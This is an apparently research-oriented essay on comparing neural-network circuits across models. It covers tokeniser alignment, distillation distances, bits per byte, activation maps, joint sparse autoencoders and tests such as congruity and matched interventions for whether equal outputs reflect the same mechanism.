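Suppose two models complete the sentence about Mary and John going to the store. Model A has "Mary" as a token and gives it a probability of 0.60. Model B has no such token. It gives "M" a probability of 0.70 and, after "M", gives "ary" a probability of 0.90.

The probability that B writes "M" and then "ary" is 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.63. This is the number to compare with 0.60, rather than 0.70, because "M" could also begin "Mark" or "Michael".

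B could also spell the name as "M", "ar", "y". If "ar" has a probability of 0.02 after "M", and "y" has a probability of 0.70 after that, this split adds about 0.01, which brings the total to 0.64. The probability along one split is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of the text, as Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*. The other splits usually add little, because a tokeniser normally splits a word the same way throughout the training text, but they can add more for long or unusual words.

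The two probabilities must also refer to the same event. B's 0.64 includes "Maryland", because B might continue with "land" after "M" and "ary". If A has a separate token for "Maryland" with a probability of 0.02, we can add that to its probability for "Mary". The probability that the text begins with "Mary" is then 0.62 for A and 0.64 for B. Alternatively, we can exclude "Maryland" from both by requiring a space or punctuation mark after the name.

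Logit differences need only a small change. The difference between two single tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and this ratio is also defined for words with several tokens. Ignoring the small corrections above, suppose A gives "John" a probability of 0.15 and B gives it 0.14. The log ratios are then ln(0.60/0.15) = 1.39 for A and ln(0.63/0.14) = 1.50 for B. Averaging the squared difference between the two models' log ratios over many prompts gives an ordinary functional distance.

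Scoring only the first token of each name is quicker, but it fails if both names start with the same token in B's tokeniser. If B splits both "Mary" and "Mark" after "M", a high probability for "M" doesn't show which name is more probable under B.

When B splits a name into two tokens, we also have to choose how to produce the second one. B predicts "ary" at a new position, after "M", and we can either run the circuit there too or let the full model finish the word. Using the full model could hide a failure in the circuit. Running the circuit at both positions is a harder test for B's circuit than for A's, which only has to produce one token. This choice is part of the definition of B's function and should be reported.

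*Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) divides the surprisal of a correct multiple-choice answer, measured in bits, into three parts: the surprisal of giving any of the listed options, of choosing the correct one, and of writing it in a particular form. Accuracy depends only on the choice between options. In 49 released models, changing the tokeniser mostly affected the surprisal of giving any listed option at all.

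In our example, we can isolate the choice between the two names by considering only the cases where the model writes one of them. A then chooses "Mary" with probability 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80, and B with probability 0.63/(0.63 + 0.14) = 0.82. We can compare these numbers to test whether the two circuits choose names alike. To test whether they make the same predictions, we also need to compare how often each model would write something else.

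### Comparing whole distributions

Methods for comparing more than one or two words come mainly from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities. When the two models use different tokenisers, distillation needs a way to make their probabilities comparable.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-sorted probabilities | How concentrated each distribution is | Which token has which probability |
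| Shared vocabulary | Probabilities of tokens that both models have | Tokens that only one model has |
| Span likelihoods | Probability of the text that actually occurs | How the remaining probability is divided |
| Common support | The same, plus selected alternatives | Differences among all other continuations |
| Byte-prefix marginalisation | Nearly all of one distribution, rewritten in the other vocabulary | Differences that appear only later in a word |
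| Projection table | An approximate version of the whole distribution | Some of the order of the pieces in a word |

Universal Logit Distillation (ULD) sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and compares entries of the same rank. Suppose one model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and another gives "Mary" 0.2 and "John" 0.8. Both sorted lists are (0.8, 0.2), so the distance is zero even though the models prefer different names. ULD is therefore unsuitable for most circuit comparisons.

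A method called GOLD compares identical tokens directly and uses ranks only for the rest. It would detect the disagreement about Mary and John if both vocabularies contained the names. However, it would compare Llama 3's probability for "201" with Qwen3's probability for an unrelated token of similar rank.

**Spans and alternatives.** Span methods add up each model's log-probabilities over a shared chunk of text and compare the totals, as in the calculation that gave 0.60 and 0.63 for "Mary". They keep track of which text is being scored, but treat everything else as a single alternative. If both models give "Mary" 0.60, a span method counts them as agreeing perfectly, even if one would otherwise output "John" and the other "Susan".

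Yang and colleagues also keep some of the alternatives. When "120" in one model lines up with "1", "2", "0" in the other, they hold "1" and "2" fixed and vary the last digit, which gives ten matching continuations, from 120 to 129. A final category collects the remaining probability, so each distribution still adds up to 1.

For a circuit, we could choose the categories from the task instead. With "Mary", "John" and "anything else", A has probabilities of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, and B has 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23. The KL divergence from A to B is about 0.002. Merging outcomes never increases KL divergence, so this is a lower bound on how much the models' predictions differ, but the categories still separate the two names that matter for the task.

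**Byte prefixes.** Wang and colleagues convert model A's distribution to model B's vocabulary. They assign the probability of each A token to the longest B token that it starts with. Suppose A gives "Mary" 0.60, "Maryland" 0.02 and "Mark" 0.06, and the longest match in B for all three is "M". The converted probability of "M" is their sum, 0.68, compared with B's 0.70. After "M", the converted probability of "ary" is (0.60 + 0.02)/0.68, or 0.91, compared with B's 0.90.

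This conversion is exact if each of B's tokens fits inside one of A's and B always uses the longest matching token. Wang and colleagues report that their student's tokens spanned several teacher tokens at fewer than 1% of training positions, but these exceptions can be important. For example, their student marks the end of its reasoning with a single token, while one teacher needs three. No single teacher token contains the whole marker, so the basic conversion would give it almost no probability. They correct this by multiplying the teacher's probabilities for the three tokens, which gives a lower bound on the marker's probability. For comparing circuits, it makes sense to convert from the vocabulary with longer tokens to the one with shorter tokens.

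**Projections.** Sreenivas and colleagues use a table that spreads each student token over the teacher's pieces. For "201", the pieces "2", "0" and "1" get weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009, rescaled to add up to 1. These weights make models that agree appear to disagree. If the student is certain that "201" comes next and the teacher is certain that "2" comes next, the projected distribution gives "2" a probability of only 0.90, so the KL divergence is about 0.10 instead of zero.

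The table can also change during training to reduce the gap between student and teacher. This is reasonable for distillation, but a table fitted to bring two models together will understate the distance between them. Anyone using such a table to measure distance should fix it in advance or fit it on other models.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACTD*, tested a conversion more directly by mapping a teacher's distribution into the student's vocabulary, using the first piece of each token, and then mapping it back. The recovered probabilities differed from the originals, so the mapping loses information, but this difference may overstate the error in a comparison. For example, if "Mary" and "Mark" both become "M", no reverse map can separate them, even when "M" has the right probability.

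They also found that the teacher's many unlikely tokens together put substantial probability on student tokens outside the main candidates, so a distance that comes mostly from unlikely tokens is especially suspect.

### What the training results show

Yang and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma students with each method under the same conditions. The table shows the students' average scores, in percent, on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

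| Method | Llama, Qwen3 teacher | Llama, Phi-4-mini teacher | Gemma, Qwen3 teacher | Gemma, Phi-4-mini teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training without a teacher | 30.8 | 30.8 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Rank-sorted (ULD) | 29.2 | 32.5 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| Shared vocabulary, then ranks (GOLD) | 31.0 | 35.0 | 22.2 | 21.5 |
| Span likelihoods (ALM) | 31.9 | 32.5 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| Projection or relaxed matching (X-Token) | 32.5 | 35.2 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
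| Common support (CSD) | 33.8 | 35.8 | 27.7 | 29.0 |

Some of these results match what we would expect from the information each method discards. GOLD's Gemma students solved none of the programming problems, and Yang and colleagues suggest this was because the shared vocabulary lacked line breaks and other code tokens. But the scores measure how well a student learned, not how accurately a method measures the distance between two models.

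Wang and colleagues trained one student with three teachers. Rank sorting cannot distinguish "Mary" from "John" with any of them, yet among the three earlier methods that trained on the student's own text, it came first with two teachers and last with the third. Wang and colleagues' own byte-prefix method did best with all three teachers, beating the strongest alternative by 3.7 to 6.6 points.

Niu and colleagues raised a Llama student's average score from 35.1 to 40.7 using span likelihoods, while ALM, which also compares spans, reached only 35.7. A major difference was that their student trained on its own generated text, so the gain reflects the training procedure as well as the comparison. Zhang and colleagues had good results from keeping only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens and pushing the student's other probabilities towards zero. That may help a small student model the likely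 tokens, but a distance should not treat a model's unlikely predictions as if they had zero probability.

A more exact conversion can make training worse. Wang and colleagues found that one student's pass rate on programming problems fell from 49% to 9% late in training because it no longer indented its code correctly. Tokenisers group spaces and tabs differently, so the converted probabilities partly reflected the teacher's grouping rather than how far it would indent the line. Ignoring positions where the token was only spaces or tabs, about 3.5% of the aligned positions in code, prevented the collapse. A functional distance on code could also mistake differences in grouping for differences between the models, so it is safer to treat each run of spaces as one chunk.

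### Whole texts and bits per byte

We can avoid alignment by scoring complete texts. For any tokeniser, the log-probabilities of a text's tokens sum to the log-probability of the whole text under that tokenisation. This is why we can use the vectors in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* to compare models that have different vocabularies.

Totals can hide differences between models, because a model that predicts the names in a text poorly can have the same total as one that predicts the verbs poorly. Most of the text is also irrelevant to a circuit that chooses between names. We could instead score each sentence with "Mary" and with "John" at the end and subtract, which gives the log ratio again.

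Researchers often divide the total by the length of the text in bytes and report bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Many describe it as independent of the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it isn't, because

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

Two untrained models that assign equal probability to every token can get different scores in bits per byte. Suppose the first has 2¹⁵ tokens, so each takes 15 bits to encode, and its tokens cover 4 bytes on average. The second has 2¹⁷ tokens, which take 17 bits each and cover 5 bytes on average. On 40 bytes of text, the first uses ten tokens and 150 bits, or 3.75 bits per byte, while the second uses eight tokens and 136 bits, or 3.40 bits per byte. The second model's better score comes entirely from its tokeniser.

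Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the score of such models on English web text was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best vocabulary size was 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian. Two published English tokenisers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training, because one allows tokens to cover more than one word.

Bits per byte is also a weak guide to ability when tokenisers differ. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models with the same layers, trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers. The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark scores was 0.02 for grammar, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for school mathematics. Lower bits per byte should mean better performance, so a strong link would give a correlation near −1.

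This is a more serious objection to ranking models than to measuring the distance between them. The two untrained models assign different probabilities to the same text, so the distance between their predictions shouldn't be zero. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can simultaneously give only the true distribution the best score, give identical predictions identical scores, and give all untrained models the same score. Bits per byte meets the first two conditions but not the third. One popular alternative divides each token's probability by how common the token is, but it can give identical predictions different scores, which would be worse for our purpose.

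Comparing log-probabilities chunk by chunk is more informative than comparing two averages over the whole text. To check whether a difference comes from training, we can use the distance between untrained models with the same two tokenisers as a baseline.

The text should also come from a source independent of the models. Wang and colleagues measured how well a teacher predicted its students' writing. One student had collapsed into repetition, which is easy to predict, and the teacher's score on its text fell from 0.449 bits per byte before training to 0.155. That student was the closest to the teacher by this measure. When the students predicted the teacher's writing instead, the same student scored 0.248, slightly worse than its 0.242 before training.

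### Learned maps between activations

Activations have no shared vocabulary or byte form, but we can pair them at points where both models have read the same text. In the earlier sentence, we would pair Pythia's activation at "ark" with Qwen2.5's at "watermark". With enough of these pairs, we can calculate CKA or train a map that predicts one model's activations from the other's.

Model stitching is a test in which a learned map connects the first layers of one model to the last layers of another. If the combined model still performs well, the map has supplied what the later layers need. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) stitched together Pythia, a transformer, and RWKV, a recurrent language model. It left both models' weights unchanged and trained one small network to convert between them.

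A combination of Pythia's first 5 layers and RWKV's last 27 answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as RWKV alone, but no combination matched Pythia. The combined models were also much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, which the map was not trained on.

Kotama and colleagues deliberately chose models with the same tokeniser, number of layers and activation width, and they caution that their result doesn't show a general shared representation. Different tokenisers would make stitching harder. For example, Qwen2.5 has a token that ends after "paraph" but Pythia doesn't, so a map from Pythia to Qwen2.5 would have to construct the activation at that point from Pythia's activations at neighbouring tokens.

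A successful map may also do some of the computation itself. Suppose one model's activations contain x₁ and x₂, and the other's contain x₁·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. A linear map from the first model's activations predicts none of the variation in the product. A map with a single bilinear unit predicts it perfectly, but only because the map does the multiplication, which the first model had not done.

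Even a linear map can produce false agreement if we test it on its training data. With 4,096 activations and 10,000 pairs, it would explain about 41% of the variation in random targets. Testing on new text removes this effect but not the multiplication in the previous example.

A useful control is to train the same kind of map from an untrained model that uses the first model's tokeniser. The untrained model's activations carry information about the text but contain no learned computation. If it predicts the second model nearly as well as the trained model does, the trained model's success is weak evidence of similarity. Reporting results for both a linear map and a more flexible one also helps.

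### Features trained on two models

Another approach is to look for features that two models share. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes each of 162 vision models by 50 feature dimensions and measures how consistently each dimension recurs in the other models. The most widely shared dimensions also predicted activity in macaque visual cortex and human judgements of similarity. Brain recordings are a useful outside check because they don't depend on the match between the artificial models.

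Another approach is to learn one set of features for several models at once. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A joint version uses the same dictionary to reconstruct the activations of two models given the same input, so feature 12 in one model automatically corresponds to feature 12 in the other.

This correspondence comes partly from the training objective. Suppose one model has the fur detector from Olah and colleagues' example and the other the detector for dogs' bodies. Because both detectors respond to many of the same pictures, a joint dictionary may save space by using one feature for both, which would make the models appear to share it. Testing the detectors on cats and hairless dogs would reveal the difference, but ordinary photographs might not.

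A joint method can also make two models look less similar than they are. *SPARC* (2025) criticises an earlier joint method because its training only loosely encourages the models to use features in the same way, so one concept may activate different features in different models.

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, ICML 2026) extends joint features from single layers to whole circuits. It builds on cross-layer transcoders, which replace parts of a network with sparse features that can affect several later layers. Its version, Universal Circuits, covers two vision models at once and is trained for sparse features and faithful outputs.

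They gave both models the same image and found the features that each needed to recognise a class such as "rabbit". The features that appeared in both models' circuits, typically a few hundred per pair, preserved 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available to both models but appeared in only one model's circuit.

These results suggest that the models have much in common, but classification accuracy is a lenient test because two networks can arrive at the same class through different computations. Thasarathan and colleagues provide stronger evidence by transferring a class from one model to the other without further training the receiving model. This shows that features from one model can be useful in the other, but not that the researchers would have found the same features if they had analysed each model separately.

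Vision models are easier to compare because two of them can receive the same image and return scores for the same classes. For language models, the equivalent input is the same text up to a token boundary that both tokenisers share. Pythia splits "watermark" into "waterm" and "ark", while Qwen2.5 encodes it as one token, so a feature that Pythia uses only between those two pieces would have no counterpart in Qwen2.5.

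## Checking whether equal outputs come from the same mechanism

Two circuits can return the same output for every input and still use different algorithms. This is the main objection to comparing circuits by the functions they compute, because researchers usually study a circuit to learn how a model gets its answers. Even in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, outputs alone rarely identify a single explanation. Reading or changing the internal activations helps, but researchers first have to decide which internal differences matter.

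### One function, two algorithms

Suppose a network receives three numbers, each from 1 to 3, and must determine whether they are a permutation of 1, 2, 3. It could sort the numbers and check that the result is 1, 2, 3. Or it could count, for each number, how many of the others are smaller, and check that no two counts are equal.

| List | Sorted list | Smaller entries | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
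| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 1 | Yes |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 1 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | No |

Counting and sorting agree on all 27 possible lists, so the functional distance between them is zero. Counting works only because three different numbers from 1 to 3 must be 1, 2 and 3. On the list 1, 2, 4, which includes a number outside that range, counting gives "yes" and sorting gives "no".

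Sometimes outputs give no evidence about the mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks, one recurrent, with four noisy units that feed back into one another, and the other a chain of units without feedback. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks produce each output with the same probability, so no number of trials can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. The output probabilities match only at that delay, so reading the output at another time might also distinguish the networks.

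### How many explanations fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or ways to describe their neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

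They also worked in the other direction, starting with candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 minimal mappings that passed the test perfectly. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network.

Some of these circuits may differ only in how we label them. If a neuron is active only when both inputs are 1, we can call it an AND gate, or a NAND gate if we treat low activity as 1. We then change the description of the next neuron to match. A network with two binary inputs also has only four cases to get right, so many circuits can fit. In larger models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

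Testing more inputs doesn't necessarily show which of several equally accurate circuits is closest to the full network. A series of forum posts, whose third part is *poking and editing the circuits*, repeated the XOR exercise with two hidden layers of two neurons and again found several circuits with perfect accuracy. The series then compared their logits on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the normal range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). The two leading candidates gave different logits, but neither was consistently closer to the full network. When the network was trained without noise, one candidate did better on noisy inputs and another on the enlarged ones.

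The series had more success with interventions, which set an internal activation to a chosen value. According to its fourth part, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, these helped to show which circuit was the better explanation. An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes A and B, and returns 1 if either node is 1. Here is what the network and three candidate circuits return when X is 0:

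| | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three circuits match the network for both values of X. If we prefer the smallest circuit, A and B tie, and we rule out the only circuit that also matches the network under the interventions. This example is easy because we know which nodes to change, but in a language model we would have to find them.

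### Congruity

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what either algorithm is. Many networks can implement one algorithm, so they compare collections of networks instead of a single pair. Their score, congruity, works as follows:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task. This should leave the algorithm intact.
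2. Draw two variants of model 1 and one of model 2. Check whether the first variant's activations are closer to those of the other model 1 variant than to those of the model 2 variant.
3. Repeat step 2 with the models' roles reversed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of trials in which the variant from the same model was closer, for model 1 and model 2 respectively.
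5. Calculate congruity as 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

The distance between two variants is the error when a linear map predicts one variant's activations from the other's, using whichever direction gives the larger error. If the two collections are indistinguishable, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5 and congruity is 1. If variants of the same model are always closer to each other than to the other model's variants, congruity is 0. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.8, congruity is 0.3.

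Sun and Toneva first calibrated the score on lists of ten numbers, using six algorithms for detecting permutations, four that began by sorting and two that looked for duplicates. They hard-coded each algorithm as a transformer, then trained 100 variants of it with between two and six layers. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate.

Each algorithm had high congruity with itself. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. If the 0.43 includes each sorting algorithm's comparison with itself, and those scores are close to 1, the average between different sorting algorithms is only about 0.24.

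This is good evidence that congruity can separate broad types of algorithm, though the test favoured it. Training made each variant respond to interventions in the same way as its hard-coded original, which built in some of the internal similarity. The 600 models also didn't all compute exactly the same function. As the paper describes it, one of the sorting algorithms checks only that the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list are equal, so it would accept a list of ten 4s.

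The second experiment used IOI, the task of choosing between two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task, while the Pythia models share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its circuit with the outputs those heads would produce if the names were swapped. On 200 sentences, average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

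Two pairs did not fit this pattern. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium had a raised score, as did Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the heads that copy a name to the output may be similar in these models.

They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech after a few examples and ordinary next-token prediction. Congruity between them was 0.48 over all tokens, and about the same for articles and prepositions. It was higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, with a medium effect size. This fits the idea that predicting these tokens depends mostly on grammar. But these two different tasks scored higher than the sorting algorithms did on average, so congruity scores from different experiments are not comparable.

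### What the score depends on

Congruity can be 1 even when the two collections are easy to tell apart. Suppose the variants of model 1 are almost identical, while those of model 2 are scattered widely around them. Variants of model 1 are always closest to each other, so p₁ is 1. Variants of model 2 can all be closer to model 1 than to each other, which makes p₂ 0. Congruity is then 1 − |1 + 0 − 1| = 1. This can easily happen in high dimensions, where two points scattered in random directions are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the centre. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would show whether this effect explains the unexpected matches between GPT-2 and Pythia.

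The score also depends on knowing which components lie outside the circuit. Sun and Toneva reply that this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because we only need components whose removal doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But in the network with nodes A and B, we can remove either node without changing the output, while removing both destroys it. Variants based on a list of individually unimportant components can therefore fail at the task. The list may also change with the examples used to find it, as the circuits in *Certified Circuits* did. Each variant should at least pass a test of its outputs before we use it.

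Relying on linear maps can make one algorithm look like two different ones. For example, if one model stores a number as a single value and another stores it as a point on a circle, no linear map can turn the value into the point. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that representations with complicated shapes may need a broader measure.

A low score can also have causes unrelated to the algorithm. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and architecture, and either difference could make their activations less alike. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way. If congruity between the families were still near 0.13 on that task, the score would reflect differences between the families more than differences in algorithm.

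Sun and Toneva support the method with three theorems, but these establish less than they seem to. One gives a lower limit on the distance between two algorithms:

(d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Here d is the distance between the models' activations, Δ is a limit on the difference between their outputs, and L measures how sensitive the activations are to changes in the circuit. δ₁ and δ₂ limit the error when a linear map converts between each model's layers and its output. A lemma in the paper's appendix proves that d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ under the same assumptions. The lower limit is therefore never above zero, so it adds no information beyond the fact that a distance can't be negative.

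Another theorem gives an upper limit on the same distance. This limit includes the spread of each algorithm's possible implementations, so it stays large for an algorithm with many different implementations, even if the two models' activations match perfectly.

The third theorem concerns congruity and gives a lower limit on p₁, the share of trials in which variants of the same model are closer. As printed, the limit includes a margin that can be any positive number, and a large enough margin always makes the limit 100%. That can't be right, because p₁ is 50% when we compare an algorithm with itself. The proof works if the distance between the two algorithms is greater than the spread of the first one's implementations, but we would have to know that already. The evidence for congruity therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

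### Whether the algorithm matters

One reply to the original objection is that two circuits that agree on every possible input have no difference left to explain, as long as nobody modifies them. Sun and Toneva give this view some support by proving that if we don't fix a level of description, any two models with equal outputs share an algorithm, because we can describe both as a single step from input to output. Sorting and counting are different algorithms only at a level of description that includes the sorted list or the counts, and we can't tell from the networks' outputs that we should use that level.

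A related, pragmatic view is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If it predicts the model's behaviour and lets researchers change that behaviour, it may not matter that 84 other circuits exist.

Intermediate steps are worth examining because nobody tests every input. If we know that a circuit counts, we know to try the list 1, 2, 4, which a random sample of valid lists would never include. The steps also determine what happens when someone changes the network. A network that copies X through A alone computes the same function as the one with both A and B, but removing A breaks only the first network. Anyone who plans to edit, prune or fine-tune a model therefore needs to know which mechanism it uses.

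Both views can be right, because two circuits that compute the same function behave identically when unmodified but may respond differently to changes. In practice, researchers observe equal outputs only on a sample of inputs, so even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to examine the mechanisms.

Networks with the same accuracy often differ internally. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even. All were 100% accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer. A set qualified if copying its activations from a second sequence made the network give that sequence's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads,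 while five models with the same architecture each needed two.

These counts are weak evidence of different algorithms, however. Two networks could store the same information but spread it over different numbers of units. The counts also depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a change in a pair of heads' success rate from 89.9% to 90.1% can change the count. With a threshold of 95%, the count for one language model went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training.

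### Comparing functions inside the network

We can compare the functions that two circuits compute at matched internal points, which is stricter than comparing only their outputs but doesn't require identical networks. Each point needs a defined input and output, as a circuit does. For example, the first half of the sorting algorithm gives 1, 2, 3 for both 3, 1, 2 and 1, 3, 2, while the first half of the counting algorithm gives different results for the two lists. No map from the sorted lists can recover those counts, because sorting discards the original order. In a transformer, we would have to read the component's own output to see this, since the residual stream may still contain the original list.

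We can also change matched internal values and compare the final outputs. Suppose each algorithm is running on 1, 2, 2, and we replace some of its intermediate values with those from 3, 1, 2:

| What we replace | Sorting | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 2: no | 0, 1, 1: no |
| All three values | 1, 2, 3: yes | 2, 0, 1: yes |
| Third value only | 1, 2, 3: yes | 0, 1, 1: no |

Replacing everything doesn't separate the algorithms, but replacing only the third value does. To turn this into a distance, let f(x; x′) be the first circuit's output on x when the chosen internal value is replaced by the one computed on x′, and define g(x; x′) similarly for the second circuit. The average of ‖f(x; x′) − g(x; x′)‖² over pairs of inputs is a functional distance that includes the intervention. If we replace nothing, it is the ordinary functional distance. The more internal values we match and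 replace, the stricter the comparison.

The result depends on which internal points we match. We paired the third sorted number with the third count, and a different pairing might agree more often. Sun and Toneva cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted mappings can align any network with any algorithm. We therefore need to limit the allowed mappings before the test and check the chosen mapping on new inputs.

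### A sequence of checks

A claim that two circuits are the same should say at what level they are the same. These checks go from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. Fix each circuit's inputs, outputs and ablation, then measure the functional distance on shared inputs. Compare it with the distance between repeated searches on one model. If the outputs don't correspond, use CKA and accept a weaker claim. If both networks are bilinear, tensor similarity can also cover untested inputs.
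2. Write down at least one rival algorithm and test inputs where it would give a different answer. For permutations, 1, 2, 4 is more useful than another thousand valid lists.
3. Run each circuit on the other's task variants, and report the smallest difference the test could have detected. In the copying task with common and rare tokens, Makou and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own tokens only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.
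4. Look for alternative circuits in each model, and remove components together as well as one at a time to expose backups like A and B. If a model has several good circuits, compare all of them before claiming that the two models differ.
5. Choose matching internal points on one set of inputs, then compare outputs under matched interventions on another. Makou and colleagues did this type of test by exchanging internal activations between prompts with common and rare tokens, and found them interchangeable.
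6. Use enough interventions for the size of the difference. He and colleagues found that reading a circuit's success rate from 100 prompts led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this still happened 16% of the time. Halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold takes roughly four times as many interventions.
7. Run the whole procedure on a pair of circuits known to share an algorithm and on a pair known to use different ones. If it can't separate the second pair, passing it says little about the mechanism.
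8. If there are no obvious internal points to match, try congruity. Confirm that every variant still does the task, report p₁ and p₂ separately, and repeat the measurement on an unrelated task to see how much of the score comes from the model family.

Two circuits that pass only the first three checks behave similarly on the tested inputs. Claiming that they share a mechanism also requires the matched interventions in check 5, and the claim covers only the internal points that those interventions changed.
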